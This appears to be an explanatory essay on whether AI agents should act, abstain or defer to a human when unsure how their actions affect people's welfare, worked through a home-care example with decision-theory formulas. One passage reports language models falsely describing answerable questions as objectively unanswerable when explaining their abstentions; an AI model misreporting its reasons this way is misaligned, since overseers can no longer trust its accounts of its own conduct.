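# Whether AI systems should abstain or defer when they do not know how their actions will affect people's welfare

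## Choosing for people whose welfare is unknown

AI systems edit records, make payments and help run care on people's behalf, and a mistake in this work can harm someone. Often the system has no reliable estimate of how its actions will affect the people concerned. It can act on its best guess, follow a rule that guards against bad results, decline to act, or hand the choice to a human. Decision theorists, moral philosophers and machine-learning researchers have all studied this choice, often using the same words for different things.

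Many debates in ethics start from thought experiments in which the outcome of each choice is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the trolley case as one in which turning the trolley will certainly kill one person and leaving it will certainly kill five. Someone who arranges care for a frail person cannot be certain how each option will affect that person.

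### The home-care case

Suppose an AI agent manages the evening arrangements of a frail woman living at home. It can move her tonight to a respite home, which offers short stays with staff on hand. She is too ill to be interviewed, so the agent cannot ask her what she wants. Moving her is worth +10 if she is better off moved and -6 if she is not, and leaving her at home is worth 0. The agent can also ask a duty nurse, which subtracts 1 whether or not she is better off moved. Let *p* be the probability that she is better off moved.

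| What the agent does | She is better off moved (probability *p*) | She is not (probability 1 - *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her | +10 | -6 |
| Leaves her | 0 | 0 |
| Asks; the nurse says move | +9 | -7 |
| Asks; the nurse says leave | -1 | -1 |

The +10 and the -6 are amounts of welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. The +10 therefore excludes benefits the move might have for others, such as letting the woman's daughter sleep or saving the care company money. Some philosophers write "wellbeing" instead of "welfare", and Ridge treats the two words as interchangeable. Hawkins (2021), in *Theory without Theories*, equates well-being with what is good for a person and considers no concept more important for clear thinking about medical ethics, though she finds that medical ethicists have said little about it.

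Expected welfare is the sum of each possible result's welfare multiplied by its probability. Moving her has an expected welfare of 10*p* - 6(1 - *p*), or 16*p* - 6, and leaving her has an expected welfare of 0 for any *p*. Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the general method in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The decision maker lists the possible states of the world, assigns each a subjective probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected welfare. The calculation is easy once *p* is given, but *p* is hard to determine.

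The default is what happens if the system does nothing, here another night at home. Scoring it at 0 sets a reference point for the scale and doesn't mean that staying home does her no harm.

### Abstaining, refusing and deferring

An agent abstains when it takes no substantive action and leaves the default in place. It defers when it passes the decision to a human and carries out the answer. An agent that abstains leaves the woman at home, while one that defers calls the nurse, gives up the 1, and may well move her.

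Machine-learning researchers use "abstention" more broadly than we do here. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, adopt a scheme in which a model may abstain because the query is ambiguous, because it lacks the knowledge, or because an answer would go against human values. The benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstention, but gives no credit to an agent that silently halts partway through a task. In our narrower usage, an agent that asks a human a question and then follows their instructions has deferred rather than abstained.

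Refusing on principle is also different from abstaining for lack of an estimate. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses in which a system declines a request to maintain safety and ethical standards. Suppose a relative tells the agent to move the woman so he can go through her papers. The agent can refuse without any view about *p*, and learning *p* exactly would not change its reason. If the agent were abstaining only because it had no good estimate of *p*, getting one would remove that reason.

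Some pauses are neither abstaining nor deferring. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that an agent should stop before its next step when it lacks something that step requires, and keep the task open. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much, the agent cannot yet make a valid payment. It then asks for the missing detail, runs one limited check, or hands over to a human. Handing over is deferring. A limited check, such as reading the thermostat in the woman's flat before deciding anything, is neither, because the agent keeps the decision and is only gathering information.

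Deciding whether to defer also requires an estimate of how reliable the other person is. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that researchers who train systems to defer usually model the performance of the human expert who takes over. The table above shows the result of each answer the nurse might give, but we can't say what asking her is worth without knowing how often she is right.

Abstaining resembles what philosophers call suspension of judgment, a neutral stance towards a question as opposed to belief or disbelief. *Abstaining machine learning* (Schuster, 2025) compares suspension of judgment with the output of classifiers (programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of answers) that can also return "abstain". These classifiers abstain when an input is an outlier, unlike anything in the training data, or when it is ambiguous, with evidence for several answers at once. Schuster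 counts an outlier as a positive ground for suspending, whereas with an ambiguous input suspension is only the fallback when no answer has enough support. The frail woman could pose either problem, since her illness might be so rare that the agent has no comparable records, or it might be common and the records evenly split.

Schuster also argues that whether the machine's abstention counts as suspending judgment depends on how engineers build it. In an "attached" design, the classifier picks an answer in the ordinary way, and a separate component blocks that answer if its certainty falls below a threshold. Schuster denies that this is suspension, because the system has already answered the original question and the threshold settles a different one, whether that answer is certain enough. In a "merged" design, "abstain" is one of the outputs the classifier chooses from, so it is a response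 to the original question. Schuster thinks this comes closer to suspension.

The comparison applies only partly to an agent that acts. Schuster confines it to systems that make predictions and sets robotics aside. A doctor can suspend judgment on whether the woman is better off moved, but she will still spend the night in one place or the other. *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (2026) also discusses the philosopher Jane Friedman's view that suspending judgment on a question means inquiring into it. If she is right, an agent that leaves the woman at home and stops inquiring has abstained without suspending judgment.

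### Four kinds of ignorance

An agent may not know the facts, such as whether the flat will be cold by morning or whether an unfamiliar bed will leave the woman confused.

It can know all of that and still be unsure what is good for her. Suppose she would be warmer and calmer in the respite home but had always wanted to stay in her own bed. The move probably helps her if welfare consists in pleasure, but it may not if welfare consists in getting what one prefers. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* describes someone in this position, who is sure that what is good for individuals is what counts morally but unsure what is good for them.

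With two residents and one free bed, the agent also needs to know how one person's gain compares with the other's. Their choices reveal little about this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a constant to a person's reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves her best course of action unchanged. They call this unproblematic, and for one person it is, since the order of her options stays the same. But it also means that the two residents' choices could be the same whichever of them would gain more from the bed.

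Lastly, the agent may not know which moral view is right. Perhaps the woman's settled wish to stay at home gives others a moral reason to respect it, even if the move would be better for her. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* treats this kind of uncertainty as a harder problem than uncertainty about well-being. It makes sense to compare amounts of value between two theories of well-being, because both are about what is good for individuals. But utilitarianism and Kantianism use such different notions of value that a comparison seems impossible.

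The probability *p* covers ignorance of the facts and ignorance of what is good for the woman. It leaves out uncertainty about how to compare different people's welfare and how to weigh welfare against other values, because the case has one resident and counts only welfare. (If part of the burden of asking falls on the nurse, though, the case already involves a comparison between people.) Better records mostly reduce ignorance of the facts. In *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, Elliott similarly distinguishes technical uncertainty, such as noisy or incomplete data, from social uncertainty, which comes from competing values and deliberately vague rules and which more data will not remove.

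### Why there may be no estimate

Sometimes nobody measured the people in question. Dominitz and Manski report that over 40 per cent of income answers are missing from the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey of households, and that the survey's response rate fell from close to 90 per cent to 67.1 per cent in about a decade. They show that if an outcome lies between 0 and 1 and nothing is known about the people without data, the whole group's average can lie anywhere in an interval as wide as the missing fraction.

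Suppose a care company has moved 100 residents like this woman and followed up 50, of whom 25 did well. The share of all 100 who did well is between 25 and 75 per cent. Adding another thousand residents with the same rate of follow-up would not narrow that range. An analyst can reduce it to a single estimate of 50 per cent by assuming that the missing residents resemble the others, but that seems doubtful with frail people, since those who drop out of contact may well be the sickest.

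Even complete follow-up would not yield *p*. A resident is better off moved if they do better than they would have done at home, but each resident spends the night in only one place, so follow-up can't reveal both outcomes. Randomised trials help with this when everyone complies and nobody drops out, but Dominitz and Manski note that such trials are rare.

Where welfare goes unrecorded, designers can fall back on a proxy, something a computer logs anyway, such as the cost of a person's care or the links she clicks. Cost depends on what care she could get as well as on what she needed, and clicks depend on what caught her eye. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a proof of this kind of confusion for choices between pairs of options. Its model writes the log-odds of choosing option *i* over option *j* as

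β(*v*ᵢ - *v*ⱼ) + η

where the *v*s are the values of the options, β is the attention the chooser pays to the difference, and η is the pull of whatever she would pick by default. Choose any values and any degree of attention, and some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choices exactly. Say the woman's daughter ticks "stay at home" on nine forms out of ten. She may think it better for her mother, or the form may come with that box already ticked. More forms of the same design will not separate the two explanations.

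Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could work out what she wants. In their model, the observer sees only her behaviour, which is produced by a reward function and a planner. The reward function sets out what she values, and the planner, which contains all her good sense and biases, turns those values into behaviour.

Suppose that the woman, when she was well, turned down every respite stay she was offered. She may have preferred home and chosen sensibly. She may have reliably chosen the worse option, when she would have loved a stay. Or she may not have cared either way and refused out of habit. All three explanations fit her refusals, and so does an explanation based on any other preferences, because for any reward function there is a planner (a way of turning preferences into actions) that ignores it and produces the observed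 behaviour. Watching her for longer would not help, because the observer already knows everything she would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this is unsurprising, and they spend most of their paper explaining why choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The crude accounts, in which a person is perfectly rational, perfectly anti-rational or indifferent, are among the simplest, because each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the length, so a sensible account of the woman is about as simple as one that gives her exactly the opposite wishes. A realistic account, in which she mostly knew what she wanted but was forgetful and afraid of change, requires a longer program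 because it has to specify how forgetful and how afraid she was.

The result has limits. Program length depends on the programming language, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" one, and the claim that realistic accounts are far from the simplest is a conjecture supported by argument. Nor does the paper conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes. The paper takes this to show that they share assumptions about what others want and how rationally they pursue it, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A designer has to put some such assumption into the machine, but it need not be perfect. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a wrong model of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors can shrink as the model improves.

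Abstaining still risks a bad result when an AI system knows this little about people's welfare. Regret is how much worse an option's result is than the best result available in the same circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if any reward function might be the true one, every policy, including never acting, risks at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur.

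### The positions, and two meanings of "never abstain"

There are four main answers to what an agent should do with a poor estimate of *p*.

- Never-abstain maximisation: always take the option with the highest estimated welfare, with no separate provision for holding back.
- Cautious rules: pick the option whose worst result is least bad (maximin), or whose largest possible regret is smallest (minimax regret), or keep within fixed limits whatever the estimates.
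- Holding back under an incomplete ranking: leave the default in place when neither option is better and they are not equally good either.
- Deference: pass the decision to a human and carry out the answer.

Their supporters disagree about whether doing nothing is neutral, whether the nurse would choose any better, and whether a machine can have a duty to do something it cannot do.

"Never abstain" can describe two kinds of system. One has no option to hold back. An ordinary classifier is like this because it can only output one of the possible answers, and so is care software that must book a bed somewhere every evening. The other kind can hold back but treats doing so like any other option. Leaving the woman at home scores 0 and the alternative scores 16*p* - 6, so the agent leaves her there whenever 16*p* - 6 is below 0. Such an agent may hold back quite often, which makes the name a little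 misleading.

Schuster describes a training method that uses the same idea. A wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, a right answer gets none, and abstaining gets a penalty in between, say 0.2. The system then does best to abstain whenever its most likely answer has less than an 80 per cent chance of being right. With two possible answers, the penalty for abstaining has to be below 0.5, because guessing at random has an average penalty of 0.5 and the system would otherwise gain nothing by abstaining.

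Merely offering an AI system the option to abstain can change what it does. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which language models had abstained when "Unknown" was among the choices, and retested the models without that choice. They got about 66 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models described the question as objectively unanswerable in at least 94.6 per cent of cases, which is a good reason to distrust a model's own explanation for abstaining. The paper also treats the abstentions as a bias, which is harder to accept without knowing the penalty for a mistake. Under Schuster's scheme, answering with 66 per cent accuracy carries an average penalty of 0.34, so a model was right to abstain if the penalty for abstaining was 0.2, but should have answered if it was 0.4.

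## The case for always choosing the highest expected welfare

Defenders of always maximising expected welfare start from the point that leaving the woman at home has consequences too. She may have a comfortable night there or a cold one, and an agent can weigh those outcomes by their probabilities, just as it weighs the outcomes of moving her. If leaving her has an expected welfare, the agent can compare it directly with that of moving her. A separate rule for holding back would either favour the same option as this comparison, and so be unnecessary, or make the agent choose an option with lower expected welfare.

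At *p* = 0.5, moving her has an expected value of 16 × 0.5 - 6 = 2 and leaving her has an expected value of 0, so the agent moves her. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.375. At *p* = 0.4, the move will probably turn out badly, but its expected value is still 0.4 because she would gain more from a good move than she would lose from a bad one.

Much of the rule's appeal comes from its results over many choices. Suppose 100 residents face this choice at *p* = 0.5 and their results are independent. Moving them all has an expected total of 200 and less than a 1 per cent chance of a total below zero, while leaving them all yields 0. About half of those who move lose 6, but each of them had an even chance of gaining 10. These figures depend on *p* being right. If the true probability is 0.3, the expected total is -120, and an overall loss becomes more likely as more residents move.

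### What coherence requires

Defenders also argue that an agent that doesn't follow expected-value reasoning will make choices that defeat its own aims. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that a decision maker should discard dominated options. In the home-care case, not asking the nurse dominates giving up 1 to ask her and then ignoring her answer. But moving the woman does better in one state and leaving her does better in the other, so dominance doesn't determine whether to move her.

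The case for maximizing expected welfare is stronger when several decisions are considered together. Suppose two residents of the same building would each benefit from being moved only if the power fails tonight. Moving the first changes welfare by +10 if the power fails and -6 if it doesn't, and moving the second changes it by +8 or -7. An agent that moves only the second resident gets +8 or -7. Moving only the first would have yielded +10 or -6, which is better whether or not the power fails. No single probability of a power failure could justify the agent's choices, because leaving the first resident makes sense only if the probability is 0.375 or below, and moving the second only if it is about 0.47 or above.

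An agent avoids this mistake if it leaves both residents at home or moves both. The argument requires an agent to be consistent across decisions, and an agent that always holds back can meet that requirement.

Money pumps are a related argument. Suppose an agent ranks respite home A above B, B above C, and C above A, and will accept a small loss of the woman's welfare for each move up its ranking. It can transfer her from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C, leaving her in the same home with three losses of welfare. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) restates a similar result for probabilities. An agent that doesn't revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, can accept a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

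Several theorems show, roughly, that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain coherence axioms, it chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) cites those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey, but points out that this result can be trivial, since a utility function defined over whole histories of actions can describe any behaviour.

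Completeness, one of the usual axioms, requires the agent to rank every pair of options or count them as equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits the philosopher Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive money-pump defence of it. Suppose an agent ranks "home with a night visit" above "home without one", but has no ranking between either of these and the respite home. It might trade home with a night visit for the respite home, then trade the respite home for home without a visit, and end up with an option it ranks below the one it started with. Elliott Thornley replies that the agent can refuse any offer it ranks below an option it has already turned down. Sami Petersen has turned this reply into a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete rankings from money pumps. The reply seems to work, but it makes the agent's choices depend on what it rejected earlier.

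Even if every axiom holds, utility can differ from welfare. Consider an agent that counts losses of welfare double. It scores a bad move at -12 instead of -6, so at *p* = 0.5 moving the woman is worth -1 and the agent leaves her at home. This agent satisfies the axioms as well as one that counts gains and losses equally. No money pump works against it, because it also maximises the expected value of something, though not of welfare.

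The economist John Harsanyi tried to close this gap. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that he used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to derive a measure of social welfare that adds up individuals' utilities, and claimed to have given classical utilitarianism a modern foundation. Amartya Sen objected that the theory doesn't support this claim, because its utility functions represent how people rank gambles, and further argument is needed to show that they measure how well anyone's life goes. Mongin and Pivato instead emphasise that Harsanyi's theorems extend poorly to Savage's framework, where probabilities are subjective, as they are for an agent that has to form its own view of *p*.

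So defenders must also assume that a unit of welfare lost matters exactly as much as a unit gained, which doesn't follow from coherence. The example of the 100 residents gives this assumption some support, since someone who cares about the total over many independent cases has little reason to count losses double. The assumption is less persuasive for a single decision about one frail woman.

### Putting a price on abstention

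How often a maximiser abstains depends on the penalty for abstaining. The standard formula is Chow's rule, published in 1970 for systems that classify inputs. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and *d* for abstaining. If the most likely answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 - *q*. The system should answer only if that is no more than *d*, which means *q* must be at least 1 - *d*. With *d* = 0.2, *q* must be at least 0.8. Schuster's training penalty produced the same threshold in this way.

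The system may not need a precise probability to apply the rule. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) observe that when the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two possible answers, the system only has to determine whether the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. The researchers use this to train classifiers that, in theory, abstain correctly without estimating the probability.

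Leaving the woman at home carries no fixed loss of this kind. It forgoes 10 if she would be better off moved and nothing if she wouldn't, which is why the threshold is 0.375. Many people would want more confidence than that before sending a frail woman out at night. A maximiser can require it by counting a bad move as more harmful. If a bad move were worth -40, the agent would move her only when *p* was above 0.8. Anyone who accepts expected welfare as the standard but insists on 80 per cent confidence must therefore think that a bad move does four times as much harm as a good move does good. They may well think so, and they have to state that judgement to do the calculation.

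Language models are often scored in ways that give them no reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer also scores zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 - *t*) points for an error, so that answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake).

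Other researchers have used different scales for the same purpose. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 - *t* for a correct answer and subtracts *t* for a wrong one, so answering is worth *q* - *t*. *I-CALM* (2026) gives 0.4 points for admitting ignorance. Answering is worth 2*q* - 1, which is more than 0.4 only when *q* is above the threshold of 0.7.

| Scoring scheme | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer only if *q* is above |
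|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual benchmark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *I-CALM* | 1 | -1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, at *t* = 0.85 | 0.15 | -0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, at *t* = 0.9 | 1 | -9 | 0 | 0.9 |

A model may not follow a stated confidence threshold for answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

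Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. These are small models. In an earlier test, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

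Engineers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, but then they need reliable probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class of answer. Moon's external threshold did clearly better than the "I abstain" line at 0.5 when Moon adjusted the confidence scores on the test questions, but did worse than that line at 0.75 when Moon adjusted them on a different set.

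Agents that take many steps pose a further difficulty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Chow's rule still solves the problem Chow posed, but an agent can't gain much by following it if its confidence is no more informative than its step count.

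### Equal shares when nobody knows who benefits more

Maximizing expected welfare can also give a definite answer when the agent doesn't know how one person's gain compares with another's. Suppose the agent has 100 hours of a carer's time to divide between two residents, Ada and Ben. One gains 6√*x* from *x* hours and the other gains 2√*x*, but the agent doesn't know which is which. For both residents, each extra hour adds less than the one before.

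The economist Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that a planner in this position should divide the total equally. Call the two functions *u* and *v*, and let Ada have *x* hours. With even odds on who has which function, the expected total is

½[*u*(*x*) + *v*(100 - *x*)] + ½[*v*(*x*) + *u*(100 - *x*)].

Collecting the terms for each person gives

½[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] + ½[*u*(100 - *x*) + *v*(100 - *x*)].

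If *g* = *u* + *v*, the expected total is the average of *g*(*x*) and *g*(100 - *x*). Since *u* and *v* are concave, *g* is too, so its average at two points is never more than its value halfway between them. The point halfway between *x* and 100 - *x* is always 50, so no division can give a higher expected total than *g*(50), which an equal split achieves.

In this example the equal split yields 8√50, or 56.6, whoever has the larger gains. An agent that knew who gained more would give that person 90 hours and the other 10, for a total of 63.2. An agent that guessed wrong would get only 37.9 from the 90-10 split, so guessing at even odds yields 50.6 on average. An agent that doesn't know who gains more should therefore choose the equal split, even though it knows some other split would be better. Frank Jackson's drug case, a standard example in ethics, has the same structure.

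A little information justifies a small departure from equality. If the agent is 60 per cent confident that Ada gains more, it does best to give her about 60 hours, for an expected total of 56.9. Defenders of maximisation can fairly point out that, in this example, no confidence threshold exists below which the agent must hold back.

Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, generalised Lerner's theorem. According to Stewart's *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (2021), Sen's version covers any number of people and doesn't require social welfare to be a simple sum. It assumes that the total to be divided is fixed, that individual and group welfare functions are concave, and that every way of matching people to individual welfare functions is equally likely. Tesfatsion extends this work to people whose subsistence needs differ.

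Each condition matters in care work. If a course of treatment takes 100 hours and half a course does nobody any good, the gains aren't concave and an equal split between two residents helps neither. If the agent is allocating one bed for one night, it can't split the bed. Suppose the bed is worth 6 to one of two residents, Ada and Ben, and 2 to the other, with even odds on who would benefit more. Giving it to either has an expected value of 4, so maximising expected welfare requires the agent to fill the bed but doesn't determine who gets it. Over a fortnight, the agent could divide the bed by alternating nights, and the case for an equal split would apply again if each resident's early nights help most.

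Tossing a coin for the bed is also worth 4. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi. A planner who cares only about the sum of welfare is indifferent between giving an indivisible good to one person outright and tossing a coin for it, but Diamond thought that only the coin gave the other person "a fair shake". A maximiser can toss the coin when the options tie exactly. But if the agent's estimate for Ada rises to 4.1, she gets the bed every time, and Ben's claim to a chance has no weight. Stewart notes Sen's warning that Diamond's example shows at most that fairness should sometimes override the usual axioms.

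### Even odds and how to divide the cases

*Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) calls the equal odds Lerner's most controversial assumption. The equal odds rest on the principle of indifference, according to which someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give each the same probability. But the same evidence allows different lists of possibilities. For the frail woman, the agent might list "better off moved" and "not better off", which makes *p* 0.5, so it moves her. Or it might list one way for the move to help, by keeping her warm, and three ways for it to fail, through confusion, infection or distress. That makes *p* 0.25 and the move worth -2, so the agent leaves her at home.

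Stewart quotes the economist Ian Little's criticism of Lerner: "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." Dominitz and Manski object more generally to researchers adopting subjective probability distributions that have little credible basis. They also warn that the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of states the decision maker considers.

This objection is weaker against Lerner's case than against the home-care case. If the agent has exactly the same information about Ada and Ben, exchanging their names changes nothing, so any fair way of listing the possibilities has to treat them alike. "Better off moved" and "not better off" aren't interchangeable like this, so a probability of 0.5 that the woman would be better off moved needs support from records or expert judgment.

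Stewart drops Lerner's assumption of equal odds and allows the planner every possible probability. Suppose two people share $100, and receiving $*x* raises one person's welfare by *x* and the other's by √*x*, but the planner doesn't know which person is which. An equal split raises total welfare by about 57 in either case. Giving one person $99.75 and the other $0.25 raises it by either 100.25 or about 10. Several rules that extend expected utility to sets of probabilities permit both divisions. Lerner's conclusion therefore needs either equal odds or a more cautious rule of choice, such as maximin, which Sen proved also selects the equal split.

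Maximisers also reply that the agent can't avoid taking a side. If it leaves the woman at home, it acts as though *p* were no higher than 0.375, so it might as well ask whether it has grounds for that. This is useful advice, but it doesn't show that the agent must have a probability, because it can leave her at home by following a rule that doesn't use one.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

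The option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that a decision maker who takes such estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their example, in which three options are all worth 0 but the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

The effect grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. Suppose the agent is comparing ten respite homes, each truly worth 0 to the woman, and the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate averages about 7.7, so the agent moves her and she gains nothing. If every home were truly worth -3, the highest estimate would still average about 4.7, and she would usually end up worse off. The curse biases the agent towards action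 here because it knows the flat well and its errors all concern the alternatives.

The size of the disappointment also depends on the options' true values. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results but upheld the finding that disappointment shrinks as those values move further apart.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the agent would expect of such options before looking at this one. In the simplest version, with normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

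*m* + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (estimate - *m*)

where *m* is the prior mean, *s* is how widely true values vary around it, and *e* is the standard error. Say that moves like this are worth -2 on average, with a spread of 2. An estimate of 7.7 with a standard error of 5 then shrinks to about -0.7, and the agent leaves the woman at home.

When all ten estimates are equally reliable and share one prior, shrinking them preserves their order, so it affects only the comparison with the flat. When their reliability differs, shrinking can change which home ranks highest. With a prior mean of 0 and a spread of 3, an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 5 falls to 2.1, while an estimate of 6 with a standard error of 1 falls only to 5.4. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) develops a model in which the prior's spread can differ from one effect to another.

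This reply defends maximisation well, because the error was in the estimates and the agent still chooses the option with the highest expected welfare after correcting them. But the correction needs a sound prior. If the residents the care company failed to follow up were the sickest, its records will make the average move look better than it was, and the agent will shrink its estimates towards a figure that is too high.

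### Systems that cannot hold back

All of this assumes that leaving the woman at home is an option, but care software that must book a bed every evening doesn't have that option. It moves her even at *p* = 0.2, when the move is worth -2.8. Better estimates won't help, because even if shrinkage puts every bed below 0, the software will still book the one with the highest value.

Some AI systems have the option to abstain in principle but learn from data collected without that option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting human preferences for training, in which people must choose one of two outputs and have no way to record that they couldn't rank them.

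Defenders of maximisation can reply that the care software violates their principle too, since leaving the woman at home was worth more than moving her to any bed. The designers should add that option and score it correctly. This reply answers the objection to the principle but does not defend software that already runs without the option. If the designers add "leave her at home" but score it at -5 because an empty bed costs the company money, the software will still move her whenever *p* is above about 0.06.

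## The case for cautious rules and fixed limits

A maximiser needs a figure for *p*, and sometimes nobody can supply a credible one. Cautious rules depend only on each option's possible outcomes, so an agent can apply them without *p*, however few records it has. Fixed limits prohibit certain acts regardless of the agent's estimates, and they are usually defined by something easier to check than a person's welfare.

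### Maximin and minimax regret

If the duty nurse is always right, asking her is worth 9 when the woman would be better off being moved and -1 when she wouldn't.

| What the agent does | Better off moved | Not better off | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her | 10 | -6 | -6 | 6 |
| Leaves her | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Asks the nurse | 9 | -1 | -1 | 1 |

Under maximin, the agent leaves her at home, because the worst result of leaving her is 0 and the worst result of either other option is lower. It won't give up 1 to get a perfect answer, even though that answer might gain her 10. Under minimax regret, the agent asks, because asking never falls more than 1 short of the best available result, while leaving her could fall 10 short and moving her could fall 6 short.

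Suppose someone counts failing to make a needed move as a loss of 10 instead of 0. To be consistent, they subtract 10 from every result in the first column.

| What the agent does | Better off moved | Not better off | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her | 0 | -6 | -6 | 6 |
| Leaves her | -10 | 0 | -10 | 10 |
| Asks the nurse | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 |

Under maximin, the agent now asks the nurse, although the regrets and the facts about the woman, the flat and the respite home have not changed.

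Maximin compares results from different columns, in this case the -6 of a bad move and the result of a missed one, so subtracting 10 from every result in one column changes that comparison. Regret is the difference between two results in the same column, so anything subtracted from both cancels out. Expected welfare also avoids the problem, because every option drops by 10*p* and their order stays the same.

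A defender of maximin can reply that the baseline isn't arbitrary. A woman who needs moving is probably having a worse night at home than one who doesn't, and scoring both nights at 0 hides this. That seems right, whether or not leaving her is morally neutral. But then applying maximin requires knowing her level of welfare in each state, whereas the other rules require only the difference that each option makes. An agent that lacks good information about welfare is poorly equipped to estimate those levels.

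Harsanyi objected that maximin ignores how unlikely the worst result is. In a 1975 critique of the political philosopher John Rawls, he imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious job nearby and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so maximin favours the tedious job however small the risk. On the original scoring, an agent following maximin would keep the frail woman at home even if a good move were worth 1,000 and only one move in a million went badly. Rawls had recommended maximin only when probabilities are very doubtful, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have intolerable results. The probabilities may be doubtful in the home-care case, but a gain of 10 matters a good deal to the woman.

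Minimax regret is less extreme, but it also ignores evidence about probabilities. If excellent records put *p* at 0.99, moving her straight away would be worth 9.84 and asking would be worth 8.9, but an agent following the rule would still ask.

When no nurse is on duty, the agent can only move her or leave her. Its largest possible regret is 6 if it moves her and 10 if it leaves her, so it moves her, as a maximiser would at *p* = 0.5. With two options and two states, minimax regret always agrees with a maximiser who assigns even odds by the principle of indifference, but it avoids that principle's main defect. Listing confusion, infection and distress as separate ways for the move to fail lowered *p* to 0.25 and reversed the maximiser's choice, but the largest regrets are still 6 and 10, so minimax regret still favours moving her.

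A more serious difficulty is that an option the agent doesn't take can change its choice between the others. Suppose the agent could also arrange a strong sedative at home. This would be worth 5 if home is the right place for her, and -8 if she needed moving, because it would hide her symptoms. The best available result if home is right rises from 0 to 5, so the largest regret from moving her rises from 6 to 11. The largest regret from leaving her without the sedative stays at 10, and the largest from sedating her is 18. The agent now leaves her at home without the sedative, though it would have moved her if the sedative had not been an option. Neither maximin nor expected-welfare maximisation has this defect.

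### Choosing when outcomes are missing

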